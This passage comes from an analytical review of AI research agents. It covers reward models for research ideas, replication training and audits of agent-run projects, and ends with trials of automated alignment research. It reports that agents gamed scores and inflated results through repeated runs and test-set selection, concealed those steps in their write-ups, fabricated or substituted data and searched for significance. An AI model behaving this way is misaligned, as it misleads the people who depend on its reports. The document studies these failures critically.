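The larger trained model's ideas beat the original model's 81.5% of the time, but training with a judge that had never learned from citations still gave a win rate of 73.0%. If 50% means no improvement, about three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on citation data. Three language models alone judged which idea in each comparison had more potential, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. The study shows that a model can learn to write proposals that other models rate as likely to be influential.

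Xin and colleagues tested Scientific Judge on short research plans they had written from papers, leaving out the results and the authors' names. It picked the plan whose paper had more citations 60.6% of the time. It picked the one whose paper had better peer reviews 51.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Tong and colleagues had reported 88.5% accuracy on a different set of papers with review scores.

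One likely reason for the gap is that an abstract usually mentions how well the method worked, which an agent can't know when choosing a project. The plans were also in an unfamiliar format, and the citation pairs covered very similar topics. Whatever the reason, a judge that does well on finished papers may do much worse on proposals.

Scientific Judge also disagreed with two experts' choices in 80% of 50 pairs, each containing a human idea and one from a language model. An agent trained on its scores might learn to propose the kind of idea that experts reject.

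Khosrowi, who also doubts that predicting what scientists will do can show which research is worth doing, argues that systems which predict promising research also steer it. This would be a further problem even for a system that predicted citations accurately. Suppose two topics are equally valuable, but 55 scientists work on the first and 45 on the second. A system predicts that the first will be more successful, and half the scientists on the second topic switch, leaving a split of about 78 to 22. Papers on the first topic will then attract more citations because more scientists are working on it and citing them, so the prediction will look correct.

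Next year's training data will then favour the first topic even more strongly. The system's measured accuracy could also improve, so an ordinary test on future papers would not reveal the problem. Agents strengthen this feedback loop, since thousands of copies could follow the same prediction on the same day. Nobody has measured the strength of this effect. A developer could detect it by assigning some agents to topics at random and comparing what they find.

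Because citations measure attention, nothing in Scientific Judge's training penalised a highly cited paper for being wrong.

### Replication

Replication seems to offer a firmer basis for reward, because the agent has to run an experiment and compare its result with a published one. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 well-known papers into 310 tasks. In each task, the agent had an hour and a seventh of a powerful graphics processor to reproduce a figure that had been hidden from it. Most of the original experiments needed far more than that, so the agent often had to design a smaller version that still tested the same claim.

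They trained a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to direct a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex. They called the result Faraday. A judge, also based on Codex, inspected the code and the agent's record of its work, with access to the hidden figure. It gave a score from 0 to 1 for each of five qualities, and the reward was their average:

1. How closely the new figure matches the original.
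2. How well the result supports the paper's claim.
3. Whether the experiment tests what the paper describes.
4. Whether the agent used its computing time well.
5. Whether the agent followed its instructions and avoided cheating.

Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but these were the tasks it had trained on. On 68 new tasks from papers that apply AI to science, it outscored both on 60%. Its average score on the new tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than Codex's. Even with a prompt refined over 24 rounds, Codex scored lower than Faraday.

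The examples suggest that the training taught Faraday useful habits. One task was based on a paper showing that a neural network could learn precise timing. After Faraday's first attempt failed, its coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. Codex, working alone, steered the network towards the right behaviour and then picked a saved version that happened to show it. In another task, Faraday repeated each measurement five times, while the best Codex attempt made each one once and reported no uncertainty. But Falck and colleagues chose these examples from the tasks where Faraday had the largest lead.

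The evidence that people agree with the judge is limited. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement between the judge and experts was 0.19, compared with 0.30 among the experts themselves. These were deliberately hard cases on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so typical agreement may be higher. In a second study, limited to cases where the judge already gave Faraday a strong advantage, experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

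A larger gap is that the reward favors matching the paper even when the paper is wrong. Suppose a published claim is false, and an agent tests it carefully and finds no support for it. The judge might give it 0 for matching the figure, 0 for supporting the claim, and 1 for each of the other three qualities, for an average of 0.6. A less scrupulous agent tries several settings until one produces the published curve. It gets 1 for the first two qualities and 1 for its use of computing time. If the judge only partly notices the cheating and gives it 0.6 for each of the remaining two, its average is 0.84. The careful agent would score as well only if the judge fully caught the cheating and gave the other agent 0 for both of those qualities.

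These scores are invented, and Falck and colleagues don't report that Faraday cheats this way. Faraday did about as well as Claude on the integrity score. But a developer can't assume that an agent trained to reproduce published results will be good at finding the wrong ones. To test this, somebody could give Faraday a mix of sound papers and papers known to be false, and see whether it can tell them apart.

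The results tell us even less about discovery, because Faraday didn't choose the questions and every task had an answer that somebody had already found. Falck and colleagues argue that filling in a paper's missing details is good practice for original research, as it is for many students. They also tried 20 variations on existing papers, each with a new dataset or a new claim, and the judge preferred Faraday to Codex on 19 of them. They add that nobody has checked whether the judge is reliable on such tasks. Even if it is, somebody else supplied the claims that Faraday tested.

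### Scoring several qualities at once

Because each reward misses something, a natural next step is to combine them. Xin and colleagues trained their own model, also called IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs of research plans from three sources. In some, one plan came from a paper with better peer reviews, and in others from a paper with more citations. The rest were artificial pairs, including plans that the researchers had deliberately made worse in a single respect. The model gives each plan a score *r*, and training minimises

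−log σ(*r*(better plan) − *r*(worse plan))

where σ turns the difference into a probability. A plan that scores one point higher than another, for example, has a predicted 73% chance of being the better one.

IdeaReward picked the plan with better reviews 67.8% of the time and the one with more citations 72.4% of the time. The best of 23 other evaluators scored 62.8% and 60.6%. It also did well on feasibility, where most of the others in a smaller comparison were especially weak. Learning from several sources therefore seems to produce a more general evaluator than learning from citations alone.

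The model agreed with experts on 98% of the pairs that compared a human's plan with a language model's. This may be partly because it trained on similar pairs and learned to recognise human ideas. Additional tests by Xin and colleagues suggest that simple shortcuts don't explain its performance.

In a more practical test, IdeaReward and other models each chose the best of seven ideas on 60 topics. Experts preferred IdeaReward's choice over GPT-5.5's in 63.3% of comparisons, excluding ties, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Training also optimizes for a reward much more strongly than choosing among seven ideas does, so a model trained on IdeaReward's scores might find tricks to raise them that never appeared in the test.

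IdeaReward still gets no information about whether findings held up. The table shows why that matters, using two projects an agent with limited computing time might consider. It assumes that each reward works as intended and that the abstract describes a false positive as confidently as a real effect.

| Project and outcome | Distance from earlier papers | Bayesian surprise | Predicted citations | Match with a published result |
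|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual hypothesis, real effect | High | High | Depends on the abstract | No score |
| Unusual hypothesis, false positive | High | High | The same as for a real effect | No score |
| Repeat of a published result, which holds up | Low | None | Depends on the abstract | High |
| Repeat of a published result, which fails | Low | High | Depends on the abstract | Lower |

None of the four rewards separates the first two rows, and neither would their average. Only a new test of the unusual hypothesis could separate them. Surprise is the only reward that clearly favours discovering that a widely used result is wrong, but confirming such a result earns nothing. A reward for matching a published result instead favours confirming it. A developer who wants honest checks should therefore reward a retest for its power and independence, and give the same reward whether or not the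 result holds up.

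## Audits of complete AI research projects

A finished paper depends on many choices that its readers never see, such as which dataset to use, which runs to keep and when to give up on an idea. A reward for new and positive results could distort all these choices. But an agent may also choose badly because it has poor judgement or because its designers let it see information they should have hidden. Several groups have examined complete projects closely enough to distinguish some of these causes.

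### Choosing a result by its test score

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four faults in Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, the more open-ended version of that system:

- choosing easy datasets
- letting test data leak into training
- reporting only the most flattering metric
- trying several methods and reporting whichever did best on the test.

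They invented a task that no model could have seen, in which a system learns a hidden rule for sorting strings of coloured shapes.

The clearest problem was how the systems selected results. Machine learning researchers usually train a model on one part of the data, compare versions on a second part (the validation set), and save a third part (the test set) for a single final check. If they use test scores to choose a version, the chosen version's test score tends to be too high.

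Luo and colleagues took five attempts from each of 20 projects. Within each set, the five attempts ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then copied each set and reversed the test scores in the copy, so that the attempt with the best validation score had the worst test score. Each system chose ten times from every set, for 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones. For the AI Scientist v2, they also shuffled the attempts each time.

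| Attempt's rank in training and validation | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 1.0% | 8.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 3.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 15.0% | 3.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

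A system that ignored test scores would choose the same attempts in both conditions. The AI Scientist v2 instead chose the worst attempt about half the time when that attempt had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices changed in the same direction, but less.

A more innocent explanation, that the system was avoiding possible bugs, does not fit its choices well. A careful researcher might avoid a model that does well in validation and badly on the test, because it may have a bug. But that researcher would prefer the middle attempt, the only one whose scores still agreed after the reversal, and the AI Scientist v2 chose it just 3.5% of the time.

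The fault seems to come mainly from the designers letting the part of the system that picks the best attempt see the test scores. Any system built to pick the best performer would probably use them. Hiding the scores until the choice is final would solve the problem. The harm depends on the size of the test set. If five methods are all really 80% accurate, the luckiest will score about half a percentage point too high on 10,000 test examples, but about two points too high on 500.

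### Little sign of cherry-picking elsewhere

The tests for the other faults gave less reason to think that the systems were trying to make their results look good.

Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose datasets by offering each one 20 datasets of varying difficulty and telling it to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five levels of difficulty until the researchers listed the best known score for each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest level then rose from 18% to 47%. This shift could reflect a preference for results that look impressive, although choosing datasets with very high best scores is an odd way to pursue an improvement, because those scores are hard to beat.

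To test for leaks, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so a system without access to those labels could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but the AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs. In these runs and one other, it used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs, and in one of them it logged faster training or prototyping as the reason. The substitution may therefore have begun as a way to save time, but it would still have misled readers of the papers.

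For the last test, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. They arranged the errors so that one measure looked worse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure came first in the instructions. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where that measure looked worse. It usually reported both when the colour measure came first, but in three of the ten runs where the colour measure looked worse, it left that measure out, as an agent trying to flatter its results would.

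### What the logs add

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an automated auditor, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. They gave it 200 projects for each fault, half of which had the fault. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leaks, from 46% to 80%, probably because the code shows which data the model trained on and the paper may not.

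The researchers had inserted some of the faults themselves, including the data leaks, so faults that occur naturally may be harder to find. Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the projects without a fault. If one paper in ten had a particular fault, more than three-quarters of the auditor's warnings about it would be wrong.

Newer models are much better at finding errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested automated checkers on studies of public policy. The share of known errors found by the best checkers rose from about 30% to 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. The 99% figure doesn't count false alarms, and it comes from the part of the benchmark with single errors. Even a perfect checker, given only the paper, can't find experiments that appear only in the logs.

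*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) supports checking more than the paper an agent writes. Its audit of agents' papers concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated reviewing tool, "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviewers with access to the agents' files found three kinds of failure.

### Two papers rejected by experts on the question

Luo and colleagues' systems are now old, and a made-up task can't show whether an agent's research is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger agent the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors graded its work. One question was how to describe and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when a tabular model's input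 data no longer resemble its training data.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate credits for experiments. It handled all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashed machines, with little human help beyond a software fix and a deadline extension. The authors thought its early hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own.

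They still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The persona paper did best on originality (3 out of 4) and worst on clarity (1 out of 4), so a lack of novelty was not its main problem. Its author-reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed. Both reviewers also criticised the dense writing and the agent's reliance on hand-picked or artificial data.

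The logs show how this happened. In the persona project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration, but after five it settled on the first method it had tried, which had given some encouraging results. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small experiments, and tried no new ones in the more than 100 hours left. Automated reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses, but the agent added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. It finished both projects with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

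Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agent to cherry-pick results. Kirgis and colleagues searched the agent's code and logs and found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more exciting conclusion. The agent replaced its initial, more appealing claims with negative results. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

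This is fairly good evidence against the idea that agents always bend their results towards something positive. The agent's main error was in the opposite direction, treating weak tests as proof that an idea had failed. However, it had to produce a paper and could not give up, and a negative result is a quick way to finish. Some collaborators thought settling for one so early was similar to reward hacking. The persona reviewer also suspected that the results came from choices made after the fact.

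The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been harsher than usual. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran into many of the same problems. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, leaving little for larger experiments. But it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

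### A new training method that wasn't

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved less well when its goal was to beat a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a language model that improved on a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

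Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. Epoch lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for training time and excluding gains that came from outside the method. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

Both models then repeated nearly identical training runs so that one run would score well by luck. Their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned these runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length, although these had very little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the methods were based on.

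Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", but didn't mention SDPO when it presented the method. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several experiments failed. Fable 5 also fell short of the original, even though Epoch gave it the paper to read, so implementing the idea was difficult too.

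The comparison is demanding because Epoch chose a human method that worked. Many human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, and nobody knows how often a good researcher with the same computing time would match SDPO. The misleading write-ups are a more serious concern than the low scores, because they mean a person has to check every claim.

### Looking for a significant result

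Agents that analyse data can also mislead people without faking anything. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave data on 100 people to the coding agent Claude Code and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent tested every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities (p = .019). The agent disclosed this search, but a p-value means little when it is the lowest of many.

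Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often this kind of search produces a false positive. They gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents' rates of reporting a significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The expected rate was 5%. Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

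Not every agent selects its results this way. Gunsilius and colleagues gave two agents data from a famous minimum wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the numbers looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis each time, regardless of the numbers. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

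Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction that would be impractical with human researchers. They draw many smaller samples from the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then restart the agent on some of these samples and record how often it picks the same analysis again:

corrected p = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is the p-value the agent reported. The agent picks the same analysis with frequency *a* on samples where that analysis gives a p-value of *p* or lower, and with frequency *b* on the rest. If *a* and *b* are equal, the correction doesn't change the p-value. Suppose an agent reports p = .03 and picks the same analysis on 60% of the favourable samples but only 20% of the others. The corrected value is .085, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction lowered the false-positive rate to nearly 5%.

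The correction requires the agent to describe its analysis accurately and to choose the same one fairly often. Gunsilius and colleagues warn that an agent told to "find me something interesting" may pick a different analysis every time. The correction is therefore least practical for agents free to look for anything surprising, though they probably need it most.

An agent might search in the same way without being asked for a compelling finding, so these false-positive rates don't show how much that request contributed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares instructions more directly. Claude Code and Codex each tested 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy, then another 20 times when told to favour the defensible result closest to the hypothesis. The estimates hardly changed. The share that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 19% to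 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex, differences that could easily be due to chance.

In its conclusions, Codex supported the hypothesis in 3 of 20 runs with the ordinary instructions and 5 of 20 with the new ones. Claude Code went from supporting it in 10% of runs to 90%, according to a summary by Vaughan (2026) in *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias*. It did this by leaving out rules for deciding what counted as support. A check of its calculations alone would have found little wrong.

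This experiment shows that some agents will slant a conclusion when told to, and that others mostly won't. It is weaker evidence about agents that are only told to be novel, because the instruction here was nearly an explicit request to cherry-pick.

### Pressure, poor judgement and leaky tests

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two reasons an analysis can go wrong. The analyst may be unable to find the truth, or something other than the evidence may influence the conclusion. The audits contain examples of both, as well as faults caused by the design of the test.

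| Fault | Most likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method by its test score | Leaky test | Hide test scores until the choice is final |
| Choosing datasets or metrics by their order in a list | Poor judgement | Set the datasets and metrics in advance |
| Rejecting ideas after small experiments | Poor judgement | Require a minimum statistical power |
| Repeating training runs until one scores well | Reward for a positive result | Fix the number of runs and report the average |
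| Finding significant effects in random data | Searching for a positive result | Retest the finding on data the agent hasn't seen |
| Replacing the supplied data without disclosure | Unclear | Compare the paper with the code |

The best evidence that pressure matters comes from the two projects that used GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reported a negative finding when Kirgis and colleagues gave it a research question, but inflated its results when Epoch asked it for a method that would beat a score. This comparison is only suggestive because the projects differed in many other ways, including the software around the model. Nobody has yet given the same agent the same project with and without a reward for positive results and then audited everything it did.

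Poor judgement and pressure can also make each other worse. Epoch's models started repeating training runs when they were struggling to make real progress. A more capable agent would have less reason to inflate its results, because it would more often have real improvements to report, but it might also be better at hiding the inflation when it had none.

Better instructions may not improve an agent's judgement much. Kirgis and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 revise the agent's instructions and tools after trial runs, but its changes didn't fix the main problems. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite a study in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around it for only 1.5%. They also suggest that models learn too little about failure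 from published papers. That could explain why the agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study dropped individual ideas too early but never restarted a failing project from scratch.

Bisht and colleagues recommend a central register for all hypotheses that AI systems generate, which would make selective reporting easier to spot. But Epoch's models inflated their scores by repeating runs of a single method, which a list of hypotheses wouldn't reveal. A developer would also need to register the number of runs and check it against the logs.

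## Automated alignment research: trial runs and the argument about undetected errors

An inflated result does the most harm when people rely on it to decide whether an AI system is safe. Developers have still begun to hand alignment research to agents, because they have far more ideas than people to test them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported two large trials in 2026. In both, agents made fast progress on problems with a clear score. Both trials also tested whether agents do better when they explore more widely.

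### Nine agents and a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. *Weak-to-strong supervision* is a small-scale version of that problem. A weak language model labels some examples, and a stronger model learns from the labels. The aim is for the stronger model to outperform the weak one despite the mistakes in the labels.

The usual measure is *performance gap recovered* (PGR). EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, gives the formula:

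PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97.

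In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher and student were small open models that had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran its own experiments and sent its predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code.

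The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers weren't looking for new methods and worked far fewer hours. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts for scoring on the test set.

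### Different starting points

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that inspect a model's internal workings or changing how much each training example counts. The other team received no directions. The directed team improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. The undirected agents soon settled on similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

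To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each step, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' ideas across these families in bits (−Σ *p* log₂ *p*), whereas Chen, Zhao and Cohan scaled theirs to a maximum of 1. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits, the highest possible value for a team of nine. If six agents use self-training and the other three each use a different family, the entropy is only 1.45 bits. The undirected team's entropy collapsed quickly as its agents concentrated on self-training and a few other families, while the directed team's ideas stayed varied.

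The result supports starting agents in different places, but the experiment seems to have used only one team of each kind. Agents that read each other's findings are not independent, so chance could explain part of the gap. People also chose the directions, and some may have helped because they were good suggestions, whether or not they differed from the rest. A third team, with one good direction for all nine agents, would have helped to separate the effect of good suggestions from the effect of different starting places.

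Wen and colleagues drew further lessons from smaller runs during development but did not test them at full scale. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse than with vague directions. The pool was heavily weighted towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work. A fixed workflow also did worse than no workflow, because it rushed agents into full experiments before they had tested the premise on a small scale.

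Wen and colleagues also argue against searches that keep or drop ideas purely by their scores. Such a search can preserve variety by favouring neglected directions, but it may abandon a good idea that failed because of one bad setting, which an agent could find in the training logs and fix. Access to the logs is not enough, though, since the agent that Kirgis and colleagues audited could read its own and still gave up on most of its ideas after small experiments.

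Several very different methods beat the human baseline. One used only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted patterns in the student's internal representations, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Another reached 0.68 by training first on the examples that the teacher was most confident about. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. They don't say how many of the directions they believed in also failed, so this doesn't show how accurate their predictions were overall.

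### How well the methods transferred

Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' best methods on new datasets, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one scored a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. Its score on code was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

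A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems produced a 0.5-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, the method used had a PGR of 0.78, so nobody has reported trying the 0.97 method at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect they extracted the larger model's opinions too crudely for the method to work. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

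Some of the 0.97 may be luck. Agents could train a method with many random seeds, submit every version and keep the best. If the choice of seed shifts a method's measured PGR by a standard deviation of 0.05, and the whole shift is luck, the best of 20 versions will score about 0.09 too high on average. In an extreme case, an agent used its luckiest model to train the next generation of models and then repeated the process. Submission limits stopped such behaviour only when they were very strict, at about ten submissions across hundreds of hours.

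Agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. Some used accidental patterns in the data, and others got correct answers in ways the researchers had meant to block. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

Wen and colleagues used a standard safeguard, building a second test set for each task from harder or different questions in the hope that tricks would not carry over to it. On maths and code, the tricks did carry over, so the researchers kept those tasks out of the agents' main search and recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets.

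### Variety or taste

Many people doubt that language models have research taste. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". Anthropic similarly suggests that enough cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste. Evaluating results would then be the bottleneck, because ideas would be plentiful.

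The April trial is not a clean test of this suggestion, because people had already used their own taste to choose the problem, the measure, the datasets and the directed team's starting points. The winners were then selected by PGR score.

Without such a score, producing more ideas helps much less. Suppose that one idea in twenty is good and that agents produce 100 ideas. If a reliable score identifies the good ones, the developer gets all five without having to know in advance which they were. If the developer instead has only a judge who approves 60% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones, the judge approves three good ideas and 38 bad ones, so just 7% of the approved ideas are good. With 1,000 ideas, the judge approves 30 good ones and 380 bad ones, so the share is still 7%.

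A judge that weak is plausible, since the best model in TASTE matched safety researchers' preferences between proposals only 60% of the time. Variety can still be useful without a score, because studies that use different methods are less likely to share a flaw. But when their results disagree, somebody has to judge which study to believe.

### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic's August trial used more varied problems and stricter rules. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain small open models that behaved badly. Five agents worked on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half an hour of training on one GPU.

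Before training a model, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it, and could not change the paper after seeing the result. A monitoring model checked the code against the paper and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. These rules address several faults that audits have found in AI research projects.

Chen and colleagues scored methods for each failure on three to five benchmarks. They calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. The table shows the best result Chen and colleagues report for each failure.

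| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
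| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

These figures are inflated to some degree, because each is the best of 44 to 221 attempts. The withheld tests are better evidence. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons using Petri, an automated audit in which a language model invents scenarios to provoke the failure and grades the responses.

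Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on. But the researchers submitted written proposals and could not improve them after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

The safeguards were weaker for side effects. Anthropic says the fixes did not degrade the models' general capabilities, but the full report shows that scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each fall was small enough to pass a test that could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But if the fixes had no effect and the ten results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results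 are not fully independent, since every model answered the same questions, but the pattern suggests that the fixes did make the models worse at following detailed instructions.

A longer run on a larger model shows how much can depend on choosing the right checks in advance. The highest-scoring method closed more of the safety gap than the eventual winner, scoring 48 against 22, but partly by making the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and had a check ready, without which the agents' best result would have been a less helpful model.

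### When extra variety did not help

The August agents tried few kinds of methods on some problems. Of their proposals for reducing sycophancy, 98% used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used one family of methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers.

Chen and colleagues report that the breadth of the agents' ideas did not track their performance. Their main evidence is that variety stayed roughly flat, or fell slightly, while scores kept improving. But they plot the best score so far, which can never fall, so this is weak evidence about whether more variety would have helped. In the same data, agents made about 80% of their eventual progress in the first quarter of a run, when their ideas were slightly more varied, but this is also weak evidence because early improvements are usually the easiest.

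A separate experiment on jailbreaks is more informative. Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of team seven times each. The first kind received no human ideas, the second received one human idea shared by all five agents, and the third received a different human idea for each agent. All three performed about equally well, with the teams that received no human ideas slightly ahead.

Starting with different ideas did make the search more varied at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team had an entropy of about 0.4 bits, out of a possible 3. The experiment therefore shows that varied starting ideas did not help, but not what would have happened if the agents had kept exploring.

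Different starting points helped in April but not in August. The jailbreak experiment had seven teams of each kind, so the April result may have been luck. Differences between the problems may also explain it. Existing methods were poor at weak-to-strong supervision, so settling on a familiar approach could hurt an agent's results a lot. Published techniques for preventing jailbreaks already work fairly well, so settling on one of them probably does less harm. If that is the explanation, variety is most valuable where the obvious approach is bad, but nobody has tested this directly.

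Chen and colleagues also tried requiring novelty. In two extra runs, an agent could train a method only if a language model rated it as sufficiently surprising compared with the published literature. This worked in the sense that the winning methods received much higher novelty ratings, of 64 and 66 out of 100 instead of 39 and 42. The effect on safety was mixed:

- On power seeking, the novel method matched the ordinary one on the benchmarks and was much safer in the Petri audit.
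- On sycophancy, the novel method scored higher on the benchmarks but was less safe in the audit, where it barely improved on the untrained model.

With one run for each failure, these differences could be due to chance. The sycophancy result is still a useful warning, because a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have concluded that requiring novelty had worked.

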